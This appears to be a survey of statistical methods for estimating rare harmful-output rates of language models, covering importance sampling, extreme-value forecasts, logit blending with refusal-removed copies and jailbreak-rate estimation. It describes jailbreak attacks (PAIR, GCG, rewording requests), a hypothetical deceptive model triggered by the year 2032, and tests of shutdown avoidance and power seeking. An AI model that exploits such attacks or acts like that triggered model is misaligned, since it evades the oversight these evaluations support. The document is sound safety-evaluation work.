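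The weighted estimate has a relative error of about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 11 billion questions for the same precision.

The evaluator doesn't know the probability of each wording of a real question. But a known failure can suggest a group of questions to sample from, such as all those with the rare abbreviation. The evaluator can count how often the group appears in the logs and draw questions from it at random. Each question's weight is the group's share of real traffic divided by its share of the test, as in stratified sampling.

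*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies a similar method to the starting states of a control system. An adaptive search first maps a region where failures are common. The sampler then draws some states from that region and the rest from the original distribution, as in a defensive mixture. Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work that used adversarial examples with importance weights to check whether image classifiers had overfitted to their test sets.

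*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* combines the search and the estimate in one algorithm. The algorithm keeps a collection of runs and repeatedly draws a possible replacement for each one from the current proposal. It is more likely to accept replacements that are closer to typical failures, and it then refits the proposal to the updated collection. Because the first runs rarely contain a failure, the algorithm uses a smooth curve at this stage instead of the pass-or-fail test, so that near misses count partially. The final estimate uses the pass-or-fail test and the importance weights of all runs.

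### Bounds from both directions

Weights correct the proportions of the failures a sampler finds, but they can't reveal any kind it misses. A statistical method can help if the evaluator has a true random sample from the failure distribution.

An unbiased estimate p̂ equals p on average, but its logarithm is on average lower than log p. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which the propensity bound also uses. For example, if p̂ is equally likely to be 0.5p or 1.5p, its average is p, but the average of its logarithm is about log(0.87p). An unbiased estimate is also unlikely to be far too high. The chance that it is at least 100p is at most 1%, since otherwise its average would exceed p.

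Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, add an estimate with the opposite bias. They developed the method to measure how well statistical models explain data. Their forward run moves in small steps from a simple distribution to the target distribution, and their reverse run starts from an exact sample of the target and moves back. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* adapts the idea to language models by including an exact sample among the sampler's partial answers.

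The simplest version has only one step. The evaluator draws n − 1 samples from the proposal, adds one failure x* drawn at random from the failure distribution, and computes

p̂ = (1/n) · [w(x*) + Σ w(xᵢ) · Fᵢ]

A run with a planted failure produces any given set of n samples p̂/p times as often as an ordinary run does, so high estimates are overrepresented in proportion to their size. The average of 1/p̂ over planted runs is therefore at most 1/p, and by Jensen's inequality the average of log p̂ is at least log p. A planted run has at most a 1% chance of giving an estimate less than a hundredth of the true value.

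If the ordinary and planted runs give similar estimates on average, the true value must be close to both. In the one-sided bell-curve example with 450 draws, the average logarithms of the two estimates differ by about 0.01, which corresponds to about 1% of the failure rate.

The method also detects missed regions. In the two-sided example, the ordinary estimate is half the true rate. A random failure has a 50% chance of lying in the missed region, below −4, and planting one from there pushes the estimated probability above 50 million, which is impossible. One planted failure has a 50% chance of exposing the missed region, and ten have a 99.9% chance. By the rule of three, if 30 independent true failures all fall in regions the proposal covers well, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the other regions contain less than about 10% of failures.

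### When the lower bound is useless

The lower bound requires the sampler to find failures. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if the sampler can return an estimate of zero, the average logarithm is also minus infinity. Replacing zeros with a small positive number doesn't help, because the bound then depends on the number the evaluator chooses.

When the true rate is one in a million and there are 10,000 draws, the plain sampling estimate is zero 99% of the time and the planted estimate is nearly always one in 10,000, so together they leave a range from zero to 100 times the true rate. With a million draws, the planted estimate falls to a geometric mean of about 1.8 in a million, but the plain estimate is still zero in 37% of runs.

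*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* reports the same problem. TinyStories-33M continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and a failure was a story that a classifier rated more than 99% likely to be toxic. Plain sampling generally found no failures, so it gave no useful lower bound. The two bounds came close together with orders of magnitude fewer samples when a learned twist, which predicts how each partial story will end, helped choose the words.

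The gap between the bounds also limits how far the sampler's outputs can be from the failure distribution. The researchers used this kind of calculation to compare text generators in a related test that weighted stories by their toxicity rating. A generator trained by reinforcement learning had a lower divergence than the twisted sampler (0.98 against 1.11) when they averaged over each generator's own stories. Its divergence was higher (1.32 against 1.07) when they averaged over the true distribution, which increases the divergence of a generator that leaves out some kinds of toxic story.

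### Why a found failure can't replace a random one

The upper bound is valid only if the planted failure is a random draw from the failure distribution, but an optimiser returns whichever failure it can reach most easily. In the two-sided example, a search that climbs from 0 towards higher values always stops just above 4. Planting that failure changes the estimate by only about 2%, so the supposed upper bound agrees with the lower bound, and both are half the true rate. Grosse and colleagues warn that approximate samples have this effect if the method that produced them missed an important region.

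Plain sampling is an exception because every failure has a weight of 1, so it doesn't matter which one the evaluator plants. But the resulting bound is poor, as the example with 10,000 draws shows.

True samples of rare failures are hard to get. In the toxic story test, they came from plain sampling, which could take hundreds of thousands of stories to produce one failure. But getting one true sample takes only about a hundredth of the draws that plain sampling needs to reach a relative error of 10%.

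Sometimes a true sample is already available. Grosse and colleagues generate artificial data from known causes, which makes those causes a true sample of what could have produced the data. Similarly, if a company picks a question and its answer at random from its logs, the question is a true sample of the questions that lead to that answer. Dangerous answers in such a random selection are true samples of all failures, provided the judge recognises them. Incidents that users report are not true samples, because users are more likely to notice some kinds of failure than others.

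### Checking one search against the other

Researchers can test a sampler by checking whether it would have reached the failures that optimisation found, even though those failures can't provide an upper bound. None of the studies above tests this check in the form described here, so it rests on a mathematical argument and isn't an established method.

For each failure x* from the failure-side search, the evaluator computes the importance weight it would have had in the sampler and divides it by the number of draws:

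w(x*)/n

If the sampler had drawn the failure x* once, it would have added w(x*)/n to the estimate. In the two-sided example, the estimate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. A failure at 4.2 would have added about 3 × 10⁻⁷, or 1% of the estimate. A failure at −4.2 would have added about 130 million, so the sampler had practically no chance of reaching it. Comparing w(x*)/n with the estimate matches the condition Beh and colleagues proved, which requires w(x*)/n to be small compared with p for practically every failure.

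The check also works for long answers to a fixed question. Suppose the chatbot writes a particular dangerous answer with probability 10⁻⁴⁰, and the altered copy writes it with probability 10⁻⁵⁰. In practice, neither would produce that exact text in a test. But the answer's weight is 10¹⁰, which suggests that the copy is much less likely than the chatbot to write this kind of answer, so samples from the copy could be missing many similar ones.

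The estimate may be accurate despite a large weight, because the missed failures may be too rare to matter. To check, the evaluator should add the new region to the proposal and repeat the estimate. If the estimate rises by much more than its standard error, the first sampler missed failures common enough to matter.

When the weights are unknown, an evaluator can start some random walks from ordinary answers and others from known failures. If the two groups keep visiting different kinds of text, neither represents the whole failure distribution. Dorman and colleagues ran several walks and checked them with the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares the differences between walks with the variation within each. They discarded samples where it was 1.1 or higher, a sign that the walks had not yet converged.

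The sampler's results also provide a check on the investigator. If the sampler finds ten kinds of dangerous answer and an investigator, given a general description of the failure, finds only six of them, the investigator's failure to find an eleventh is weak evidence that none exists.

Agreement between the searches is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three failure regions, the third of which adaptive samplers can easily miss. A second search could miss it for the same reason, especially if both use the same score function or judge. Grosse and colleagues report that even very different algorithms have given nearly the same answer with high confidence when that answer was far from the truth.

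## Extrapolating from common failures to rare ones

Even a well-guided sampler may find no failures and so estimate a failure rate of zero. The evaluator can then measure how often the model fails in settings where failures are common, or measure the probability that individual queries cause a failure, even when it is too small for one to occur during the test. The evaluator then extrapolates the trend to deployment, relying on an assumption about its shape in place of observed failures.

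### Forecasting the riskiest question

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 health questions, sees no dangerous answer, and wants to know what to expect from 100,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest query risks in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger deployment.

They rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws tends towards one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume that one of these, the Gumbel family, applies to a transformed version of the query risk Q:

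ψ = −log(−log Q)

This score rises with the risk. Under the Gumbel assumption, the share of questions above a high score ψ falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

log(share above ψ) = aψ + b

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To forecast the riskiest of n questions, they set the share to 1/n and solve for ψ.

Every tenfold increase in the number of questions multiplies log Q for the riskiest question by the same factor. Suppose the highest risk is 10⁻⁸ among 100 questions and 10⁻⁶ among 1,000. The exponent goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 for each further tenfold increase gives a forecast exponent of −4.5 for 10,000 questions and about −3.4 for 100,000, which is a risk of about 4 in 10,000. Sampling one answer to each of the 1,000 test questions would have had at most a 0.1% chance of showing a failure.

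The argument for the Gumbel family is by analogy with the training loss of language models, which falls predictably as developers use more compute for optimisation. Taking the riskiest of n questions is also a kind of optimisation. Assuming a Gumbel family also implies that the highest risk approaches 100% as n grows, so if no question has a risk above 1%, forecasts for large enough n will be too high.

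### What the forecasts measured

The main tests covered requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 requests for each. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them.

Measuring each query's risk by repeated sampling would have taken a lot of compute, so Jones and colleagues mostly used stand-ins. One was the probability that the model would write a particular harmful sentence, which takes a single run to compute but leaves out every other wording of the same information. Another was the probability of the key word in that sentence, given the words before it. This probability is much higher than that of the whole sentence, but it matches a real attack only if the attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

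They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table shows average errors as factors, converted from a logarithmic scale, so 10 means that a forecast was typically ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Bell curve through all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest query risk | 47 | 235 |
| Share of questions above a given risk | 6 | 4,500 |
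| Chance of at least one failure | 19 | 330 |

The tests used 100 to 1,000 questions. Forecasts of the highest risk covered deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 questions, and forecasts of the chance of at least one failure covered deployments of up to 500,000.

For the highest risk, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 2,500 on average. The line's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

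Much of the error comes from chance in which questions end up in the test set. When Jones and colleagues averaged the forecasts from many test sets, the typical error for the share of risky questions fell from a factor of 6 to about 2.4, but a developer with only one test set can't average forecasts this way.

They expect the method to extend to billions of questions, since on a logarithmic plot this means extending the line only a little further. But going from 1,000 to a billion questions covers six orders of magnitude, and their longest test covered three. In the example above, the exponent shrinks by a factor of 0.75 per step, and the line predicts that one question in about 7 million has a risk above 1%. With a factor of 0.8, it would be one in 84 million. The slopes for these two factors differ by about 22%, but ten points determine the slope only to within about 30% at best, even if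 the assumption is exactly right.

### Forecasts from sampled answers

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced the stand-ins with actual answers. For each substance, they sampled 100 or 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the key word. Their forecasts of the highest risk were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the actual value. Assuming that the highest risk in deployment would equal the highest in the test gave errors of about a factor of 3. When the highest risk was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment, the method predicted the change 75% of the time.

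These forecasts are more realistic but much less ambitious, because the deployments had at most 10,000 requests and the failures were already visible. A request that fails in one of 100 answers has an estimated risk of 1%. If no answer to any request fails, every estimate is zero, so there is no line to fit. The evaluator then needs a stand-in or another way to measure small query risks, such as the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues.

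A third experiment involved ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts (the instructions developers give a model before a conversation begins) for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The target then answered 107 multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. Here the query risk is the probability that the target chooses that option, so no stand-in is needed.

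For questions where no tested system prompt made the bad option more likely than the good one, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the bell curve. Forecasts of how many system prompts would make the model choose the bad option were typically off by a factor of 11, compared with more than 12,000 for the bell curve. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choices on such questions may differ from its behavior in open-ended tasks.

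Forecasts can also guide a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many attacks from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. They chose correctly in 63% of 223 comparisons, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) keeps the forecasting method fixed and instead trains agents so that their worst performance on many tasks can be predicted from their performance on a few. This would help a developer decide whether to deploy an agent, but an agent can be predictable and still fail often.

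### Rewording the question

A forecast depends on how much the risk varies between questions, and it can vary a lot even between questions that mean the same thing. Angell and colleagues had the language model Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. Grok-3 refused to reword the benchmark's other four requests, which were about biosecurity.

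For Phi-4, one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes had an estimated query risk of about one in a million, while the riskiest of its 25 rewordings had a risk of 19%. To check the estimates with plain sampling, the researchers sampled 100 answers each to 100 original requests and to the rewording of each with the highest estimated risk. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

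| Model | Original | Riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The riskiest of 25 rewordings would usually be riskier than the original even if wording had only a small effect, but a small effect wouldn't produce differences this large. Some rewordings also changed the request. For example, one original asks for help using a credit card dispute to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewording drops that word and asks only how to proceed legally.

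A test set with one wording per request can therefore easily miss the riskiest wording. An attacker who gets a refusal may be able to get an answer just by rephrasing the request a few times, without knowing any jailbreak.

### The chance of meeting a risky question

Angell and colleagues then used the estimated risks to predict the highest risk among new requests. Let F(t) be the share of questions in the reference distribution with a query risk of at most t. The chance that one random question stays at or below t is F(t). If n questions are independent, the chance that all of them do is F(t) multiplied by itself n times, or F(t)ⁿ. The chance that at least one question has a risk above t is therefore

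1 − F(t)ⁿ

Suppose one question in 10,000 has a risk above t. Then F(t) is 0.9999, and the chance that at least one of 30,000 questions has a risk above t is 1 − 0.9999^30,000, or about 95%. This is the chance that the model receives a risky question, not that it gives a dangerous answer. If t is 1%, a question just above t still gets a safe answer about 99 times in 100.

The formula is exact for independent questions, but the evaluator has to estimate F(t) from the test. Angell and colleagues use the observed share, without fitting a line to the tail. They randomly split their 7,725 rewordings into about 2,300 for the test and 5,400 to represent deployment, and the predictions matched the results well.

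This approach can't predict risks higher than any in the test. If none of the 2,300 test questions has a risk above t, the estimate of F(t) is 1, and the formula gives zero chance of a risk above t among any number of new questions. But by the rule of three, as many as 0.13% of questions could have risks that high, and the chance of meeting at least one among 5,400 would then be 99.9%. Predicting higher risks requires an assumption about the tail, such as the one Jones and colleagues make.

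The test was also easier than predicting the risk of new requests. Angell and colleagues describe a random split of all the rewordings and mention no grouping by original request. With such a split, the chance that all 25 rewordings of a request land on the same side is about 0.013%, so almost every request in the deployment set also had rewordings in the test set. The results support predictions about new wordings of familiar requests. To test predictions about new subjects, the researchers would have to keep all the rewordings of each request on the same side of the split.

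### Blending the target with a less safe copy

*Logit path extrapolation*, a method proposed in 2026, extends a trend between two models instead of between questions. One is the target. The other is a copy with its refusals removed, which complies with harmful requests far more often. At each token, the evaluator blends the logits of the two models:

blended logits = α · target's logits + (1 − α) · copy's logits

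At α = 0 the blend is the copy, and at α = 1 it is the target. The evaluator measures how often blends between the two comply with a request, plots the logarithm of that rate against α, fits a straight line, and extends it to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 30% at α = 0.4 and 3% at α = 0.6, it falls by a factor of ten with each increase of 0.2 in α, so the forecast for the target is 3 in 10,000.

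The procedure has two stages:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and move towards the copy in steps of 0.05, with ten answers per blend, until at least half of them comply.
2. Move back towards the target, with 13 to 100 answers per blend, until none comply. Fit the line to the rates from this stage.

The researchers tested logit path extrapolation on Qwen 3 4B with 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark. They kept the requests that the model never complied with in 100 answers, then sampled 100,000 answers to each to see whether it ever would. They compared methods by how well their estimates separated the requests that got at least one harmful answer from those that got none. Logit path extrapolation did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and it did better than importance sampling.

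Every blended token requires running both models, so 30 times fewer answers means roughly 15 times less computation. The importance sampling in the comparison drew its answers from the copy alone. It lacked the mixing and switching that Angell and colleagues use to keep their copy close to the target, so it was probably weaker than their method.

The main result also measures only how well the method ranks requests, so it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. A request with a risk of one in a million would most likely count as one that never fails, because 100,000 answers have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

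The method's developers acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold for other models or behaviours. Two mathematical effects could bend it in opposite directions. For any single harmful answer, the logarithm of its probability can only bend downwards as α rises, so a straight line would give too high an estimate. But the failure rate is a sum over many answers, some of which become rare more slowly than others. Near the target, the slower ones make up more of the total, which bends the curve upwards and makes the estimate too low. The two effects may partly cancel, but this is not guaranteed.

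The second effect is serious when the target fails for a different reason from the copy. Suppose the copy recommends dangerous doses because it obeys reckless users, and this kind of failure falls to one in 10 million answers in the target. Both models, and every blend of them, also confuse micrograms with milligrams once in 100,000 answers. With 100 answers per blend, the evaluator sees only the first kind of failure. Extending the line to the target then gives an estimate of one in 10 million, about 100 times below the true rate.

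### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it. They study multilayer perceptrons, simple neural networks in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to each result. The weights are random, and the inputs follow a bell curve.

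The method describes the numbers in each layer by their *cumulants*. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second describe how the numbers vary separately and together. The third and higher ones measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
2. Work out how each multiplication by the weights changes them.
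3. Approximate the fixed function with polynomials to work out how it changes them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every layer and read off the average at the output.

Wu and colleagues estimated the probability of a rare event by replacing the last fixed function with one that gives 1 for values above 3 and 0 otherwise, so that its average is the probability of a value above 3. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 numbers each, the calculation needed about as many arithmetic operations as 5,695 plain samples. Its relative error stayed below 30% for probabilities as low as about one in 570,000, where plain sampling would need about 6 million samples to be as accurate. The method remained better than every alternative they tried down to about one in 57 million.

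Like QLD, which recombines activations from ordinary inputs, this method can estimate the probability of a failure that appears in no sample. It works because the values in each layer of a wide random network stay close to a bell curve, so a few cumulants describe them well. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order departures from that curve much more important. The method would then need extra information about which departures to track. ARC suggests building up that information during training, updating it after each step, but has not yet shown how.

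Other obstacles remain even for random networks. To estimate average outputs, the method needed roughly 1,000 times less computation than plain sampling on networks with two hidden layers, but on networks with eight, its most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and the current software often takes longer to run than sampling. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and nobody has one for users' questions. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a very small network to imitate another, but ordinary training was slightly more efficient.

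### When the trend breaks

A trend can only describe failures that share a cause with those in the test. In the earlier example, one in 10 million questions uses a rare abbreviation for micrograms, and such a question gets a dangerous answer one time in 50. A test of 1,000 questions has a 0.01% chance of including one. The ten highest risks would almost certainly come from other questions, whose risks contain no information about the abbreviation.

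The questions users ask can also change. If the share of questions with a risk above t rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, users need to ask 3,000 questions instead of 30,000 to have a 95% chance of meeting one. Jones and colleagues did not test such changes. They suggest drawing test questions from past use or a small trial release, but note that attackers adapt to the model and that users find new applications for it.

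The change may also affect every question at once. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If nothing in the test suggests that date, the model's query risks could all be tiny and fit a straight line perfectly. More questions of the same kind wouldn't help. Hilton thinks methods that examine a model's internals are more promising for such cases.

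Monitoring can catch some of these changes. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest query risk during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive, so that the developer can estimate how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. This works for gradual changes, but a sudden one would cause failures before the forecast could reflect it.

Failure-side search can also check the forecast. Suppose the line predicts that only one question in a million has a risk above 1%. If an investigator then finds a type of question that the model fails 10% of the time, and it makes up one in 10,000 real questions in the logs, the forecast is too low by a factor of at least 100. The evaluator should add that type to the test as a separate group, because refitting a single line would mix two kinds of failure that may grow at different rates.

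## When no measurement says how close an output is to failure

A test of self-driving software can rank safe runs by how close the car came to a collision. A car that came within half a second of one was closer to failing than a car that never came within five seconds. Eshra and colleagues could rank answers by length in the same way, since a 15,000-token answer is closer to their 20,000-token threshold for wastefulness than a 500-token answer is. They also used greedy decoding, so each prompt always got the same answer and the same score.

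For most of the failures that worry developers, no measurement shows how close an output is to failure. Two refusals to help with fraud are equally harmless, and nothing in the text shows whether the model nearly complied. A deceptive answer can read exactly like an honest one. A judge can decide whether a finished answer is harmful, deceptive or sycophantic, but that verdict doesn't show how close an acceptable answer came to failing.

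### What a yes or no is enough for

Once the evaluator has a proposal, importance sampling needs no graded score, because its estimate uses only the weights and the verdicts. Angell and colleagues also choose their proposal from verdicts alone. But their loss adds up only the harmful answers, so if the trial answers include none, the loss is zero for every setting and can't be used to choose one. Their method can get started because steering a model away from refusals already makes harmful answers common.

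Splitting can't work with verdicts alone, because all safe answers score 0 and there is no best tenth to keep. The method then becomes plain sampling. Gradients don't help either, because a small change to a safe input almost always leaves the verdict at 0.

| Method | Needed for the estimate | Needed to guide the search |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Verdict | Nothing |
| Importance sampling | Verdict | Nothing if the proposal already produces failures, otherwise usually a score |
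| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Verdict | A prediction of how a partial answer will end |
| Weighted ensemble sampling | Verdict | Any informative way to group partial answers |
| Splitting | Score | Score |
| Gradient search | Verdict | A score that changes smoothly |

For judged failures, evaluators therefore use substitutes for the missing score.

### Ratings and classifier confidence

A judge's rating is the obvious substitute, but the five-value judge of Angell and colleagues, with its cut-off at 0.75, leaves only two intermediate levels, 0.25 and 0.5. If the failure rate is one in a million, then at best the three steps are equally likely, each with a probability of one in 100, and about ten of 1,000 samples reach the next level each time. The steps may also be very uneven. For example, if only one answer in 100,000 scores above 0, reaching even the lowest level is a rare event.

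A finer harm scale still measures how bad the finished answer is, not how easily it could have been worse. "Take 50 micrograms" deserves the lowest harm rating even if changing one word would make it dangerous.

Some definitions of failure also combine two ratings. The sycophancy test, for example, required at least 50 out of 100 for both sycophancy and coherence. A search needs a single score, and the lower of the two ratings is a natural choice. A garbled answer rated 90 for sycophancy and 45 for coherence scores 45, while a clear and honest answer rated 10 for sycophancy and 90 for coherence scores 10. The search would keep the garbled answer, even though small changes may never make it coherent.

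A classifier's confidence varies continuously, so few outputs tie. But it measures how sure the classifier is that an answer is harmful, rather than how harmful the answer is. The classifier may give 0.6 to an ambiguous but harmless remark and 0.1 to a dangerous instruction in unfamiliar wording. A search that favours higher confidence may also end at texts that merely fool the classifier, as happened in the search for toxic outputs from GPT-2.

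### The probability of a fixed bad answer

For many of their forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a stand-in, the target's probability of writing one fixed harmful answer. This probability can also serve as a score, since values as small as 10⁻¹² and 10⁻⁹ can still be told apart. If the fixed answer really is a failure, its probability is also a lower limit on the query risk.

The stand-in is misleading when changing the question also changes the wording of the answer. Suppose the evaluator writes the dangerous advice in English and the search tries a question in French. The model would probably reply in French, so the probability of the English sentence would drop to almost nothing. The search would then avoid French questions, even if they make dangerous advice more likely.

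Angell and colleagues propose replacing the handwritten answer with their importance sampling estimate of the query risk, which covers every wording that the judge recognises and the altered copy can produce. They suggest that such estimates could also guide a search for jailbreaks. The estimate gives each question a graded score even though the judge only outputs yes or no. But each score takes hundreds of sampled answers, while scoring the handwritten answer takes a single model run.

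### Half-written answers and internal representations

A half-written answer can look harmless no matter how it will end, so Liu and colleagues first group partial answers by the model's internal representations. They use k-means, a standard method for grouping similar lists of numbers.

Liu and colleagues found that the final layer's activations, averaged over all the tokens written so far, were the most reliable choice in their tests. The groups have no order, which is fine for weighted ensemble sampling, but splitting requires knowing which group is closer to failure.

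A poor grouping can be worse than no grouping. Suppose an evaluator separates 1% of the partial answers from the other 99% by a feature unrelated to failure, and gives both groups the same number of places. Half of the computation then goes to 1% of the answers, which are no more likely to fail than the rest. By the formula of Liu and colleagues, that step adds almost twice as much variance as it would with a single group.

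### Learning a score from examples

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, build a score from labelled examples and use it for splitting:

1. Convert examples of failures and of normal cases into embeddings, which are lists of numbers from a neural network.
2. Choose a *ruler*, a formula that turns an embedding into one number that should rise towards the failures. One ruler draws a line from the average normal embedding to the average failure and measures how far along it a case lies.
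3. Run splitting with this number as the score and keep the highest tenth at each level.

A high number on the ruler isn't the same as a failure. SCARCE can therefore estimate the probability P(A) that a case passes some threshold on the ruler, and then correct it:

P(failure) = P(A) · precision / recall

Precision is the share of cases above the threshold that are failures, and recall is the share of failures that are above the threshold. The formula holds because P(A) · precision and P(failure) · recall both equal the probability that a case is a failure and is above the threshold.

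Wang and colleagues first tested the method, without this correction, on a classifier of handwritten digits. A failure was a small change to an image that changed the classifier's answer. Over 100 images, a million plain samples per image gave an average failure rate of 0.403%. SCARCE gave 0.402% to 0.403% with its five best rulers, while a standard splitting method gave 0.96%. SCARCE's average error per image was about 400 to 500 times smaller than the standard method's. They attribute the standard method's overestimate to a badly set threshold, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a learned score.

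The test also doesn't show that SCARCE needs fewer runs than plain sampling. SCARCE used about 660,000 to 715,000 runs per image. At a failure rate of 0.4%, plain sampling needs about 25,000 runs for a relative error of 10%.

### The test on jailbreaks

For language models, Wang and colleagues used PAIR, an attack in which one model repeatedly rewrites a request to get another to comply. They attacked Llama-3.1-8B and counted an answer as a jailbreak if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, assigned it a probability above 0.80 of being unsafe. The embeddings came from the classifier's activations, which a small network compressed from 4,096 numbers to 64.

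The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the turn of the conversation. To make jailbreaks rare, the researchers assumed that only a fraction η of users are attackers and multiplied the success rate by η. With one attacker per 1,000 users, the jailbreak rate is 5 to 25 in 100,000. An evaluator could get the same figure by measuring the attacks' success rate directly and multiplying by η. Measuring the success rate to a relative error of 10% takes 300 to 1,900 attacks.

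The table shows the average error of six rulers for values of η from 0.1% to 10%, using the best threshold tested for each ruler.

| Ruler | Average relative error |
|---|---|
| Direction in which the embeddings vary most | 2.6% |
| Line between the two averages | 2.8% |
| Fisher discriminant, a line chosen to separate the groups | 17% |
| Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the failures | 57% |
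| Logistic regression, a trained classifier | 115% |
| Line between the averages, rotated by 90 degrees | 3,996% |

The rotated line had been the most accurate measure for the digits, and the Mahalanobis distance was also among the five best. For jailbreaks, however, the Mahalanobis distance magnified noise in 56 of the 64 dimensions and ranked answers with uncertain judge scores (roughly 0.42 to 0.77) above actual jailbreaks. Increasing the number of samples from 20,000 to 500,000 didn't correct its estimates.

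Logistic regression separated jailbreaks from other answers best by a common measure, but its estimates were poor because ordinary users vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose 10% of answers to attackers and 0.01% of answers to ordinary users pass the threshold. With 999 ordinary users per attacker, each group contributes about the same number of answers above the threshold, so the estimate is about twice the true rate. A score for rare failures therefore has to keep almost all ordinary answers below the threshold, even if it separates the groups less well overall.

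Wang and colleagues propose choosing a ruler using a version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is sensitive to this leakage. This measure ranked the best ruler first and had a rank correlation of 0.83 with accuracy. However, the comparison included only six rulers, and a 95% interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 1.

The 2.6% error also needs careful interpretation because the reference rates are themselves uncertain by about 28%. The correction also accounts for much of the low error, because precision divided by recall equals the number of labelled failures divided by the number of labelled cases above the threshold. If the same labels supply the reference rate, the correction builds that rate into the estimate, and the test mainly checks for leakage and sampling error.

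The researchers also tested a second attack, GCG, which adds an optimised string of characters to a request. The estimate was about 42% too low when they corrected it with the precision and recall from PAIR, but the error fell to 2.9% after they measured both again on GCG answers. An evaluator facing a new kind of attack would therefore need new labelled failures before trusting the estimate.

### What the guarantee limits

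Wang and colleagues also prove that, with 95% confidence, SCARCE's estimate is never more than 20 times the true probability at any level, even if the evaluator stops early. At confidence 1 − δ, the factor is 1/δ. The bound holds because the ratio of the estimate to the true probability starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average from one level to the next, so it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

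The guarantee limits only overestimation, by ensuring that the true failure probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate. Wang and colleagues at one point describe the estimate as a valid upper bound on the failure probability, but the theorem doesn't support that, because an estimate of zero would satisfy the theorem whatever the true rate. The proof also assumes that fixing each step at a tenth doesn't overstate the share of cases above the new level, which they acknowledge isn't certain with a limited number of samples.

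### The cut-off is part of the definition

A toxicity score of 5 has no meaning outside the classifier that produced it, unlike a rule that aircraft must stay 500 feet apart, which refers to a physical distance. Moving the cut-off changes which outputs count as failures and can make the failure rate several times higher or lower. Liu and colleagues had TinyStories-33M continue a story about a rhinoceros in a forest. In about a million plain samples, 4.4 in 100,000 continuations scored at least 5 for toxicity, and 28.9 in 100,000 scored at least 3, a rate 6.6 times higher.

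Failure rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even when the studies all call the failure "harmful output". An evaluator can report the rate at several cut-offs to show how much it depends on the cut-off chosen. On a five-value scale this is only a rough check, since the nearest alternatives to a cut-off of 0.75 are 0.5 and 1.

### Changing the definition after sampling

Developers may also revise the definition of failure after a test, for example because a new safety policy covers milder cases. Liu and colleagues tested whether samples drawn under the old definition are still useful. They set up each method for a cut-off of 5, then lowered the cut-off and reused the same samples. The table gives average estimates per 100,000 continuations.

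| Method | Cut-off 5 | 4.5 | 4 | 3 | Error at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (reference) | 4.4 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 28.9 | – |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 11.3 | 61% |
| Altered copy | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 12.1 | 58% |
| Weighted ensemble, harm score only | 4.4 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.0 | 14% |
| Weighted ensemble, representations then harm score (three versions) | 3.8–4.3 | 6.4–6.8 | 11.9–12.4 | 28.5–29.5 | 1–2% |

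All the methods did fairly well at the original cut-off. At the lowest cut-off, the two methods with fitted proposals estimated less than half the true rate, because they had captured only 27% and 31% of the probability that the wider definition added.

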